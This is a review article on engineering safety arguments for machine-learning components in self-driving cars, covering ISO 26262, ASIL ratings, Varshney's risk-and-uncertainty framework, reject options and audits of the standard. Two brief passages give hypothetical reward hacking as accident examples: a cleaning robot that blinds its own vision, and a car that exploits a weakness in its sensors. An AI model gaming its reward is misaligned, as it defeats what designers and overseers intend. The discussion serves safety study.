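# Engineering safety arguments for machine learning: the proposals of 2016 to 2018

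## What safety engineering asked of software before machine learning

Safety engineering aims to keep technical systems from injuring people and to show, before a system goes into service, that it is acceptably safe. By the mid-2010s car makers had an established way of doing this for software that people write line by line. Between 2016 and 2018 safety engineers and machine-learning researchers debated what to do when part of the software is a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written code. Most of them had self-driving cars in mind, where a learned component typically picks out pedestrians and vehicles in camera images and a mistake can kill. Their proposals differ a good deal, but nearly all borrow vocabulary and ideas about what needs proving from the established practice.

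### From a hazard to a test

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, is the fullest statement of that practice for cars. Published in 2011, it adapts IEC 61508, a general industrial standard. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, sets out its basic definitions. Harm means physical injury or damage to people's health, so a dented car does not count. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Since no one can remove all risk, the standard aims for the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that is unacceptable in the given context by society's moral standards. It covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, a restriction that matters a great deal for machine learning.

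Development under ISO 26262 follows a V model. Engineers work down the left arm, where they define the function, look for hazards, set a safety goal for each hazard, and refine the goals into requirements and then into a design. They write the code at the bottom and test up the right arm, where each level of testing checks the requirements or design opposite it.

Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) worked through the upper left of the V for ordinary brakes with antilock and stability functions in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, a study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. They listed nine vehicle-level hazards, including unintended deceleration, and found 159 control actions that could cause them. One is a command from the brake controller to raise the hydraulic pressure at all wheels while the driver is not braking and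 no other vehicle system has requested it. The corresponding safety goal is to prevent unintended deceleration under all operating conditions, which some manufacturers make measurable with a threshold such as 0.2 g. They derived 198 functional safety requirements from the study's eight safety goals.

Suppose one requirement forbids the controller to raise the brake pressure unless the pedal sensor or another vehicle system has sent a request. On the downward side of the V, a software engineer can turn that into a design, such as a check that compares each pressure command with the current requests, and then into code. On the upward side, a tester feeds the module inputs that contain no request and confirms that the pressure stays flat. Another tester repeats this with real sensors and valves attached, and finally a test driver confirms that the whole car does not brake by itself. Engineers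 can then trace a line of code back to the hazard it guards against, or trace the hazard forward to the code and its tests. This works because "unintended" braking has a clear definition here, which is braking that no driver or vehicle system requested.

A safety case gathers such material into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, cite the British Defence Standard 00-55, which calls for a "well-organised and reasoned justification based on objective evidence". Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation. A rectangle holds a goal, a claim to establish, and a parallelogram holds the strategy for breaking it into smaller claims. A rounded box gives the context in which a claim applies, and a diamond beneath a goal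 shows that it still needs support. Assumptions and evidence have their own symbols. For the brakes, the top goal might be that the car does not brake dangerously without a request, and the strategy might be to argue over each unsafe control action in turn. The test reports would sit at the bottom as evidence.

### How ISO 26262 grades a hazard

Because hazards deserve different amounts of effort, ISO 26262 gives each one an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (lowest) to D (highest). Engineers imagine the malfunction in a range of driving situations and rate each situation for severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries); for exposure, from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability); and for controllability, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). As Schildbach explains, the sum of the three digits determines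 the level: 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum, or a zero in any rating, leaves the hazard at "quality management" (QM), for which ordinary engineering practice suffices.

Becker and colleagues did this for 201 driving situations, which they built from variables such as speed, road surface and manoeuvre, and kept the worst result for each hazard. They rated unintended deceleration ASIL D and unintended yaw, a swerve the driver did not ask for, ASIL B. In one yaw situation, hard braking during an evasive manoeuvre at high speed, the analysts rated both severity and controllability at the maximum, but such manoeuvres are uncommon (E2), so the sum is 8 and the level is B even though the possible injury is severe. The ratings also rest on judgement. For unintended propulsion, the analysts could not agree whether one situation was C2 or C3, a difference that shifts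 the sum, and therefore the level, by one step.

Requirements inherit the highest ASIL of the goals they serve, and that level determines how much rigour they need. For software, it mostly determines the choice of methods. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, give the example of error handling, where the standard highly recommends graceful degradation, which keeps a reduced service running after a fault, at ASIL C and D, but independent parallel redundancy only at D. Hardware has numerical targets as well, and Schildbach reports a figure of 10 random faults per billion hours for ASIL D. Software has no equivalent because it does not wear out or fail at random. A coding error or a mistaken requirement gives the same wrong output whenever the same conditions return. Independent teams writing the same program tend to make the same errors, Schildbach adds, and no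 one can test software exhaustively, so the standard focuses mostly on the process that produced the code.

Taking the driver away acts directly on controllability, which measures whether an average driver could still avert the harm. The effect is easiest to see among hazards of the highest severity, S3:

| Exposure | C1: simply controllable | C2: normally controllable | C3: difficult or impossible to control |
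|---|---|---|---|
| E1: very low | QM | QM | A |
| E2: low | QM | A | B |
| E3: medium | A | B | C |
| E4: high | B | C | D |

A fault that rates ASIL B because an attentive driver could easily correct it in an everyday situation rates ASIL D when there is no driver. Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) encountered this problem in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, which assesses a function that steers a car within its lane. ISO 26262 had no clear guidance on controllability for automation Levels 4 and 5, at which the car does not count on a human to take over, and some designs at those levels have no steering wheel or pedals. They therefore assumed C3, the least controllable rating, throughout those levels. At Level 2, where the system steers and controls speed but the driver must keep watching the road, they assessed engaged and disengaged drivers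 separately. Simulator studies had found that people took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake after less than an hour of automated driving. Schildbach points out that the standard also tacitly assumes a faulty function can switch itself off and leave the car in a safe state, but a car with nobody driving has to keep functioning.

Developers can narrow the task by limiting the operational design domain, the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. Schildbach regards such limits as a partial remedy for requirements that otherwise keep multiplying. A slow shuttle on a closed campus may receive a lower severity rating, but the limits do little for controllability because its passengers can do no more about a fault than passengers on a motorway.

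### What training changes

To train a pedestrian detector, a developer collects examples, such as thousands of images in which people have marked the pedestrians, instead of writing rules for recognising them. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs agree closely with the marks. In a neural network, which is a model made of layers of simple units, these numbers are weights that determine how each unit combines the outputs of earlier units. To estimate performance on new cases, the developer keeps some examples out of training as a test set and measures the error rate, which is the share of cases the model gets wrong.

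Salay and colleagues name four properties of such models that hinder a safety assessment. The first is non-transparency. A trained model encodes its knowledge, and some encodings are much harder to read than others. In a Bayesian network for weather forecasting, each node stands for something a person would recognise, such as temperature or type of precipitation. The weights of a neural network have no such labels, and more powerful models are typically less transparent. A reviewer can read the brake controller's check and see what it does, but reading a table of weights does not give comparable confidence that the detector works as intended.

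The models also have an error rate, so a designer must assume that the component will sometimes fail. The test set gives only an estimate of that rate, with a statistical guarantee at best. Even a perfect estimate describes the average over an unlimited number of cases, and an actual fleet of cars may do worse because it meets only a finite number.

Dependence on training data creates a different uncertainty, because the examples cover only a fraction of the situations the component could encounter on the road and may not be representative. Even a representative set may contain few dangerous situations, since these are often rare. A model can also overfit, learning accidental details of its examples instead of the general pattern.

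Finally, retraining is unstable. The algorithms that train powerful models reach one of many possible solutions, and a second run on the same data may produce a model with a quite different internal structure, even if it behaves much the same. Salay and colleagues conclude that this makes models hard to debug and earlier safety assessments hard to reuse. With ordinary code, an engineer who changes one line can usually tell which parts of the old safety argument still hold.

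Even the error rate, which might look the least troubling of the four, differs from the rate of hardware faults that ISO 26262 already tolerates. Hardware faults occur at random, whereas a network that misses a person in a particular pose at dusk will miss that person again if given the same image, just as faulty code would. A learned component has repeatable errors, like software, and a failure rate above zero, like hardware. The standard covered each of these separately but not the combination.

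### When nothing has broken

The restriction to malfunctions also leaves out functional insufficiencies, a deeper difficulty that engineers had noticed before deep learning reached the car industry. A malfunction is a departure from what the designers intended, such as a dead sensor or code that contradicts its requirement. A functional insufficiency is a shortfall in what a system can do even when nothing has broken. In 2012 Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues at the testing company TÜV SÜD and the supplier Bosch argued in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* that systems which must interpret their surroundings will always have such shortfalls, however much sensors and computers improve.

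One of their examples is an airbag case that Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in 2009. The designers had defined an accident as an acceleration above a certain value. A pothole produced the same acceleration, and the airbag went off and led to a crash, although the implementation had no apparent error. Another example is an emergency brake that relies on radar. If the radar cannot measure height, a drinks can or a gully cover may look like a car, and the brake engages. The V fails here if engineers refine the safety goal of preventing unintended activation into the requirement that the brake must not engage when the system detects no obstacle. With the can in the road, the system does detect an "obstacle", so it meets the requirement but violates the goal, and a test against the requirement does not reveal the problem.

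Machine learning widens this gap. When engineers have only sample data from which to build a classifier, Spanfelner and colleagues wrote, the samples are their only specification, and it is incomplete. Testing each part of a neural network can then show that the neurons work correctly, but not that the system meets its safety goal. (Researchers came to dispute whether some perception tasks can be completely specified at all.) Spanfelner and colleagues proposed accepting some residual risk and measuring it. Engineers would identify the conditions that mislead the sensor, design tests around combinations of them, estimate how often the system would violate its safety goal, compare that with an agreed acceptable rate, and keep checking after release. Spanfelner's group wanted the second edition of ISO 26262 to include this approach.

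The industry wrote a separate standard on the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. Salay and colleagues listed it as under development in 2017, and it is now ISO 21448. Schildbach says it was needed because ISO 26262 deals with departures from the intended behaviour and leaves open whether that behaviour is itself safe. He considers this question trivial or minor for older functions such as airbags and stability control. The pothole case suggests it mattered more than he allows, though he is surely right that automated driving made it unavoidable.

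*Safety critical neural networks* (Morgan and Austin, 1995) already complained that there was no way to specify a neural network unambiguously. Kurd and Kelly, also at the University of York, observed that networks in safety-related work had mostly stayed in advisory roles because there was no convincing argument that they were safe. They proposed four criteria in Goal Structuring Notation: the network represents the desired function, or a safe part of it; its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, so that new learning does not spoil what it has already learned; it tolerates faulty inputs; and it produces no hazardous outputs. They did not consider high test scores sufficient and also wanted the network's inner workings analysed, though they admitted that constraining a network enough to allow this might reduce its performance. Kurd, Kelly and Austin published a later version of this work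 in 2007, which Salay and colleagues cite.

### Five positions

The proposals of 2016 to 2018 fall into five broad positions. Some researchers would change the learning problem itself, so that training takes account of rare, costly errors and of what the model does not know. Salay and colleagues would keep ISO 26262 and adapt it where learned components do not fit. *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017) builds a safety case for the learned function from first principles. A fourth group would contain the learned component with a monitor simple enough for the older methods to handle, and a fifth would make the car obey formal rules for safe driving whatever the learned component proposes. These positions differ on whether training data can serve as a specification, whether anyone can examine a trained model closely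 enough for the result to count as evidence, and how much can be learned from operation when the acceptable failure rates are too low for road testing alone to confirm.

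## Reducing risk and the unknown in the learning problem itself

Training a model ordinarily means minimizing its average error. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, argued that this is not enough for safety in some applications, and that developers should also reduce their uncertainty about how the model will behave. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, a preprint they later revised, extended the argument to surgical robots and self-driving cars. They start from a general definition of safety that applies to both power plants and loan decisions, rather than from ISO 26262.

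### A definition of safety

Varshney defines safety as the minimisation of both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. Every outcome of a system has a cost that society can measure, though sometimes with difficulty. An undesired outcome is a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold, so a choppy video stream is not a harm. Risk is the expected cost of harm, which a developer can calculate when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the probabilities are unknown, or only partly known, because people lack information that they could in principle obtain.

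A developer who knows that a detector misses one pedestrian in a thousand faces a risk. If the training images contained no snow, the developer also faces uncertainty about how the detector performs in snow, and could reduce it by collecting snowy images. Varshney follows the philosophy of engineering in distinguishing risk from uncertainty, although some decision theorists hold that probabilities can express all uncertainty. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, sorted 24 principles from the safety-engineering literature into four categories and found that the distinction helped to explain them.

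### Why a low average loss is not enough

In the standard mathematics of learning, X stands for the input, such as a camera image, and Y for the correct label, such as "pedestrian". The density f(x, y) describes how often each combination of an input x and a label y occurs in the world. The model h is a function that turns an input into a prediction, and the developer chooses it from a family H of candidates. The loss L is a number that measures how bad it is to predict h(x) when the truth is y. The true risk of h is its expected loss, written E[ ], over everything the world might present:

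R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)] = ∫∫ L(h(x), y) f(x, y) dy dx

Nobody knows f, so nobody can calculate R(h). The developer has m training examples, (x₁, y₁) to (xₘ, yₘ), and calculates the average loss on those instead, which is the empirical risk:

Rₘ(h) = (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), summing over i = 1, …, m

Empirical risk minimisation chooses the h that makes this average smallest. The justification is that, if the examples are independent draws from f, the empirical risk approaches the true risk as m grows. To limit overfitting when m is small, developers also restrict H or penalise complexity. Varshney grants that these methods deal well with risk, but he objects to what the formulas leave out.

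The training examples may not come from the same distribution as the data the model will be used on, a problem called distributional shift. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a project to predict which IBM employees would resign within six months. A few predictive features reflected contracts that required staff to stay for a fixed period after IBM acquired their company. That pattern was real in the records but would not continue, so a model could lower its empirical risk by relying on it and then do worse in use. Statisticians can correct for some shifts if they know how the two distributions differ, but they sometimes have no way to find out.

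Even a representative sample may leave large regions of the input space empty. The paper's example is an employee in Australia who has gone 17 years without promotion, with nobody similar in the data. The training data do not constrain h there, so its prediction depends on inductive bias, the built-in preference by which a learning method fills gaps, for instance by extending a straight line.

The true risk is an average over unlimited cases, as Salay and colleagues also pointed out, but a hospital may use a model on only a handful of patients. If the true error rate is 2%, there is about an 18% chance of at least one error among ten patients, which would make the error rate for that group 10% or more.

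Finally, the usual loss does not reflect how much an error harms people. It penalises a detector equally for missing a pedestrian on the far pavement and for missing one in the car's lane. To distinguish these errors, the loss would also have to depend on the input, as in L(x, h(x), y). It also matters whose interests the loss represents. In a project on loans for solar panels in rural India, Varshney and Alemzadeh found that using applicants' surnames raised accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made decisions less fair, because surnames there strongly indicate religion and caste. The usual loss matches the lender's interest, but not the applicant's or society's.

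### Type A and Type B applications

Varshney concluded that applications fall into two types. In Type A, predictions support decisions that can profoundly affect people's lives, such as medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing. In Type B, errors do little harm and the system works at large scale, as when a streaming service chooses a compression level or a web portal chooses its top story.

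The types differ in uncertainty as well as in the harm their errors can cause. A Type B system such as a web portal can train on billions of examples, test variants on live users and measure average performance over millions of clicks. A Type A system often makes only a few predictions, from records that may not resemble its future cases. Developers can therefore concentrate on minimising risk in Type B systems, but Type A systems need further strategies.

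Self-driving cars fit this division badly, since a car's perception system makes enormous numbers of predictions and its errors can kill. Varshney and Alemzadeh use three groups instead: cyber-physical systems, such as cars and surgical robots; decision sciences, which cover most of Type A; and data products, which cover most of Type B. Scale does not remove the uncertainty in a cyber-physical system, because training samples barely cover the range of possible situations. Nor can anyone list all the outcomes and assign each a cost. For surgical robots, Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest learning the costs from past incidents, and they drew on 14 years of adverse-event reports to the US Food and Drug Administration.

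Their treatment of data products is more open to dispute. They do not count it as a safety issue when someone sees advertisements only for lower-paid jobs, because the harm is delayed and hypothetical, but that person may still end up worse off.

### Four strategies from engineering

Varshney took his remedies from the four categories of Möller and Hansson and looked for a machine-learning counterpart to each.

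**Inherently safe design** removes a hazard instead of controlling it. For example, an airship that does not use hydrogen needs no equipment to prevent a hydrogen fire. In machine learning, the hazard is a model that relies on a quirk of its data. Developers can exclude such a model by using only models that people can interpret and by dropping features that do not cause the outcome. The IBM team used readable decision rules, which is how it discovered the pattern in the acquired company's contracts. Varshney accepts that these restrictions may reduce accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data, but considers the reduction in uncertainty worth it. Varshney and Alemzadeh add that explaining a complex model afterwards does not count as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule that the model uses.

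**Safety reserves** are what a mechanical engineer provides by making a beam stronger than its expected load requires. The safety factor is the ratio between the greatest load the beam can bear and the load in the design, and the safety margin is the difference between them. To carry the idea over, Varshney uses the symbol θ for whatever the developer does not know, such as which kinds of case will occur in use. Each value of θ is one possible world. Let R(h, θ) be the risk of model h in that world, and B(θ) the lowest risk that a developer who knew θ could achieve. The developer then limits or minimises one of two quantities:

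worst ratio = max over θ of R(h, θ) / B(θ)

worst difference = max over θ of [R(h, θ) − B(θ)]

Suppose a pedestrian detector may go into service in a dry city or a snowy one, and the developer has two models to choose from:

| | Risk in dry city | Risk in snowy city | Worst ratio | Worst difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest achievable | 0.02 | 0.10 | | |
| Model 1 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
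| Model 2 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 2.5 | 0.03 |

Model 1 matches the best achievable risk in the dry city, and its ratio in the snowy one is 0.16/0.10 = 1.6. Model 2 has a ratio of 0.05/0.02 = 2.5 in the dry city, so the ratio rule favours model 1. The difference rule favours model 2, which is never more than 0.03 above the best achievable risk, while model 1 is 0.06 above it in the snowy city. The ratio rule gives more weight to a small excess where the best achievable risk is low. The difference rule gives an extra error the same weight in either city, which seems closer to a concern with harm, though the definition of safety does not settle the choice. Both rules are for a developer who does not know the probability of each city. A developer who did could average the risks, and would prefer model 1 whenever the dry city's probability exceeded 4/7, or about 57%.

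Varshney treats fairness as another kind of safety factor, calculated by dividing the harm to a protected group by the harm to everyone else. His 2016 paper sets a minimum for this ratio, such as 4/5, which would let the harm to the protected group grow without limit. The revised version by Varshney and Alemzadeh sets a maximum of 5/4. Both formulas add up the loss over each group without dividing by the group's size. If the revised formula is taken literally, a model could pass even when a group that makes up a tenth of applicants suffers eleven times the average harm of the others, so a developer would need to compare the average harm in each group.

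**Safe fail** means that a system remains safe when it fails, as an electrical circuit does when a fuse blows. The machine learning counterpart is the reject option, in which a classifier with low confidence withholds its prediction and a person examines the case. The usual measure of confidence is an input's distance from the decision boundary, which separates inputs that receive different labels. This works where examples are plentiful, because the boundary there runs through the region where the classes overlap, so inputs near it are ambiguous.

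In a region without training data, the decision boundary may only continue a pattern from elsewhere. For example, a detector might be trained on upright adults and traffic signs. A person lying in the road resembles neither, but the image may still fall far from the boundary on the "not a pedestrian" side, so the detector makes a confident mistake and nothing triggers a rejection. Varshney therefore recommends that a human examine every rare combination of features. That takes time, and Varshney and Alemzadeh note that a system working in milliseconds can only stop in some reasonable manner, much as a dead man's switch stops a train. Even stopping may not help a driverless car, which, as Schildbach observed, has to keep functioning.

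**Procedural safeguards** lie outside the core design and include audits, training and posted warnings. For machine learning, Varshney adds software interfaces that warn people when they set up training data or evaluations badly. He also recommends open source code, which outsiders can check for hazards, and open data, because a model's behaviour depends on its data as much as on its code.

Using one strategy is no reason to neglect the others. *Safe Design*, an essay on engineering practice, takes this lesson from the Titanic, which had watertight compartments but too few lifeboats.

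### Which worlds, and how much risk?

The safety-reserve formulas work only once someone has listed the possible worlds. Suppose the detector might also have to work at night, where the lowest achievable risk is 0.10, model 1 has a risk of 0.15 and model 2 has a risk of 0.30. Model 2's worst difference rises from 0.03 to 0.20, so model 1 is now the better choice under the difference rule. If nobody had thought of night driving, nothing in the calculation would have revealed the omission. The formulas therefore cover uncertainty about which listed world will occur, but not the possibility of an unlisted one, although Varshney's definition includes "the possibility of unexpected harms". Sending unfamiliar inputs to a person goes further because it requires no list, only a way to recognise those inputs.

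The strategies also do not specify how much risk is acceptable. The threshold in the definition only determines which outcomes count as harms. In the example, each rule selects a model even if both are far too dangerous for the road. A developer can limit the ratio or the difference, but the theory does not provide a value for that limit. Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge that what is acceptable depends on society and the field of application, and contrast hundreds of thousands of deaths a year in motor vehicles with tens in commercial aircraft.

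Rueß and Burton (2022) include this missing step in the engineering method they propose in *Safe AI*. A risk analysis determines a tolerable level, and developers then reduce uncertainty until the system meets it. But developers must first identify all relevant sources of uncertainty, which again raises the problem of compiling a complete list, and Rueß and Burton admit that engineers do not yet have a comprehensive set of methods for the task.

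In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) classify accidents by where in the design process things go wrong, using an imaginary cleaning robot as an example. Its designer may specify the wrong objective, so that the robot knocks over a vase to clean faster (a negative side effect) or disables its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). The designer may know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough, for instance when the robot has to tell rubbish from lost property (scalable oversight). Or the objective may be right but the learning inadequate, so that the robot tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration) or cleans an office as it learned to clean a factory (distributional shift). Varshney's account omits much of this because it deals with predictions, not agents that explore, but both works cover badly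 chosen objectives and distributional shift. Amodei and colleagues also discuss the difficulty of listing hazards in advance. Designers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but such rules suffice only when few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five problems with real cases and identifies what the original framework does not address adequately.

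### Rejection under distributional shift

One standard correction for distributional shift gives more weight to training examples of the kinds that will be more common in use. It assumes that only the mix of inputs changes, while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Amodei and colleagues warned that this assumption is untestable, so the system may fail silently, and that the resulting estimates are unreliable unless the training and deployment distributions are close. Later theory strengthens the case for a reject option, which lets the system abstain on some inputs. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) summarises this theory as showing that a guarantee against arbitrary shift requires either such an option or assumptions about the structure of the problem.

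In practice, classifiers often reject the wrong inputs. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compared real classifiers with an ideal version that rejects all its mistakes before any correct answers. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, the ideal version could answer 80% of cases with no errors, or 90% of cases with about 89% accuracy. Real classifiers fell further below this ideal as the inputs shifted further from the training data, both on artificially corrupted photographs and on cancer-detection images from a different hospital system. Rejection no longer separated easy inputs from hard ones, and the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong". Rescaling the confidence scores to match observed accuracy, a common repair, made little difference because it mostly preserves the ranking that determines which inputs the classifier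 rejects.

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, tested a remedy relevant to Varshney's warning about the decision boundary. They scored each input by the margin between the classifier's top two answers, and by whether it lay closer to training examples the classifier had got right or ones it had got wrong. For one image classifier, they averaged the results over the ImageNet photo collection and six variants, including sketches and corrupted images. On a scale where 0 is perfect rejection and 1 is no better than chance, the margin alone scored 0.200, the distance comparison 0.225 and the two combined 0.163.

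Plain distance from the nearest training examples did poorly, scoring 0.474. An unfamiliar input is therefore not necessarily one that the classifier will get wrong, and sending every such input to a person could waste a lot of effort. Still, the combined result supports the view that the margin alone leaves out useful information. Combining methods helped less on product reviews under distributional shift, where the best combination scored 0.387 and the best single method 0.401.

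### Interpretable models in high-stakes use

Researchers still disagree about how much less accurate interpretable models are. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, presents the trade-off as a general tendency, in which rule sets, decision trees and linear models are the easiest to understand but often have modest accuracy on complex tasks. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes the trade-off as heavily debated and notes that a more accurate system does not guarantee better outcomes. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites an experiment by Johansson and colleagues on 16 bio-pharmaceutical classification tasks, in which opaque combinations of models predicted best, but interpretable models were worse by only a limited amount.

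Recent medical papers favour interpretable models but make exceptions. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) argues for models whose structure makes them interpretable, but concedes that simple scoring systems may lack accuracy on complex data. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends classical interpretable models as the first choice where safety and regulation require transparency, but advises against them where relationships are highly nonlinear.

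The accuracy lost by using interpretable models can also vary within a single application. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) evaluates interpretable rules for allocating deceased donors' kidneys on 21,574 test cases. Where two interpretable models certified a decision, the rules did essentially as well as XGBoost, a form of extreme gradient boosting, which Varshney had listed among the techniques too complex to understand. Most of the rules' additional errors came from kidneys that only one model certified. The system deferred the cases that the interpretable models left unresolved, but XGBoost was about 70% accurate on these, higher than its accuracy on kidneys that only one model certified. Deferral therefore did not pick out the hardest cases. Rabanser and Papernot found a similar weakness in confidence scores.

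Car makers have made less use of inherently safe design. Varshney and Alemzadeh knew of no self-driving car that achieved it, for example through interpretable models. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applies the four strategies to cars. It describes inherently safe AI as far off and concentrates on detecting errors during operation and making models more robust. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) also organises the available techniques by engineering strategy. The newer results on drug data and kidneys do little to change that outlook for cars, because simple models tend to do worst on complex tasks such as finding a pedestrian in a camera image.

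## Adapting the automotive safety standard to learned components

Car makers and their suppliers already know how to work to ISO 26262, and Salay and colleagues wanted to build on that. They treated a learned component as a special kind of software component and went through all ten parts of the 2011 edition to find where the standard should treat it differently from ordinary code. They found five places, all in Part 3, which covers hazard analysis, or Part 6, which covers software development.

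Such a short list is the best argument for amending the standard instead of replacing it. Safety goals, ASIL ratings and the rules for hardware apply to a car whether people wrote its software or trained it. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018), a much longer follow-up, adds another reason. For software, ISO 26262 relies on rigorous development instead of a measured error rate, and the same principle would cover a trained model if developers could train it with comparable rigour. The proposal therefore depends on whether anyone knows what rigorous training involves.

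### Where the standard does not fit

Besides functional insufficiencies, the restriction to malfunctions leaves out harm that arises from how people respond to a system that works as designed. For example, a driver may trust automated steering too much and stop watching the road. The standard treats some of these cases as "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Salay and colleagues thought this might be too simple, because a driver who uses the system properly may still lose the skill needed to correct it in an emergency. They recommended a wider definition of hazard that includes harm from complex interactions between people and the vehicle.

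They thought some strange failures could be covered without a new definition. Reward hacking, which Amodei and colleagues illustrated with a cleaning robot, could also occur in a car that loses points for driving too close to others and learns to exploit a weakness in its sensors. An engineer can trace this to a fault in the reward function, so it already fits the standard's idea of a malfunction.

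Learned components also have faults that code does not, such as a flawed training algorithm or bad training data. Salay and colleagues wanted the standard to require tools for finding these faults, and cited a technique by Chakarov and colleagues for tracing misclassifications to bad training data. Salay's group saw no need to change the analysis of failures, because a fault in a model can only make it give a wrong output for some input, which is also how most software fails. That is true of any single output, but it also matters which inputs cause the errors. If the training images contain no wheelchair users, the detector may miss most of them with little effect on its overall error rate.

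A bigger difficulty is that a training set is an incomplete specification. Salay and colleagues proposed that the standard could require conventional code wherever engineers can fully specify a function. For perception, it would accept partial specifications but require developers to specify the training set and measure how well it covers the inputs.

They doubted that better data alone could reduce the error rate enough for high ASILs. Ten conditions such as weather, lighting and clothing, with five values each, give nearly ten million combinations. They would therefore also require fault tolerance, such as redundant detectors or a safety envelope. They advised that the standard allow learning only in individual components and not encourage end-to-end systems that turn sensor data directly into driving commands.

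### Which techniques still apply

The fifth problem is the list of techniques that Part 6 prescribes. Salay and colleagues counted 75, of which 34 apply to individual software units and the rest to the architecture that connects them. They assumed that developers would use learning only inside units and would write the architecture as ordinary code. They then sorted the 34 unit-level techniques into three classes:

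| Class | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Analysis of boundary values | The tester needs only inputs and outputs, so it does not matter how the unit works inside |
| Adaptable | Walk-through, in which reviewers read through the implementation | Reviewers cannot follow a neural network's weights as they follow code |
| Not applicable | No multiple use of variable names | A trained model has nothing that corresponds to a variable name |

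Some techniques in the first class examine the unit's internals. For example, a tester can inject faults into a neural network by breaking links or changing weights at random.

About 40% of the techniques did not apply, and the share was similar among the highly recommended ones. Many others applied unchanged, but most of the highly recommended techniques in that group were for the lower ASILs, so they help least where the risk is greatest. Coding rules, such as initialising variables and avoiding unconditional jumps, may explain much of the 40%, since they make up ten of the 34 techniques in Salay and Czarnecki's later breakdown.

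The percentages rest on the judgement of three researchers and give a naming rule the same weight as a fault-injection test. Still, the audit shows that the standard was written with languages such as C in mind. This bias also makes it hard to accept software written in other mature styles, such as functional programming.

Salay and colleagues proposed that the standard specify techniques by their intent and maturity. For example, the rule about variable names is meant to prevent confusion that might hide a bug, so the standard could call for "accepted clarity increasing" techniques instead. This would open the standard to learned components, but it would also make an assessor's job harder. Deciding whether a method makes a neural network clear enough takes expertise that checking for reused variable names does not, and the field must first have accepted some methods.

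Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018), in *Automotive safety and machine learning*, discussed the audit with two experts in functional safety. They covered only the 27 unit-level techniques that the standard highly recommends at ASIL D, seven of which Salay and colleagues had classed as adaptable. The experts first answered in writing and then gave interviews of 48 and 30 minutes. They thought current tools already covered three of the seven, namely static code analysis and two measures of how much of the code the tests exercise.

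Code coverage reveals little about a neural network because the program that runs it performs much the same arithmetic on every image. Henriksson and colleagues considered it irrelevant and suggested testing sensitivity instead, to check that a slight change in the input does not cause a large change in the output. They also proposed setting requirements for the network's architecture and training rather than for the finished network, and designing tests that detect when a model is uncertain or operating outside the domain of its training data. Two interviews are too few to establish what the industry thinks, and the paper describes its results as initial.

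For *Safely Entering the Deep* (2019), Borg, Englund and colleagues held monthly workshops with experts from the Swedish car industry and surveyed practitioners outside the project. They concluded that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks). They recommended that car makers rely less on adapting techniques for single units, learn from aerospace, and concentrate on the whole system, for instance by testing it in simulation.

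### Rewriting Part 6 for supervised learning

Salay and Czarnecki went through every requirement in Part 6 and asked how it would apply to supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples. The two main obstacles they identified were that developers often cannot fully specify what a learned component should do and that people often cannot interpret the trained model.

To estimate the effect of each obstacle, they calculated what share of the standard's methods would remain usable. For a given ASIL a, the score is

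S(a) = Σ C(m) × R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a), summing over the methods m

C(m) is 1 if the method remains usable and 0 if it does not. R(m, a) is 1 if the standard recommends the method at that ASIL and 2 if it highly recommends it. Suppose there are two highly recommended methods and one recommended method, which together weigh 5. If only one of the highly recommended methods remains usable, the score is 2/5, or 0.4. Salay and Czarnecki averaged the scores over the four ASILs, separately for testing and for verification, which checks each step of the design against the step before:

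| | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but no interpretable model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

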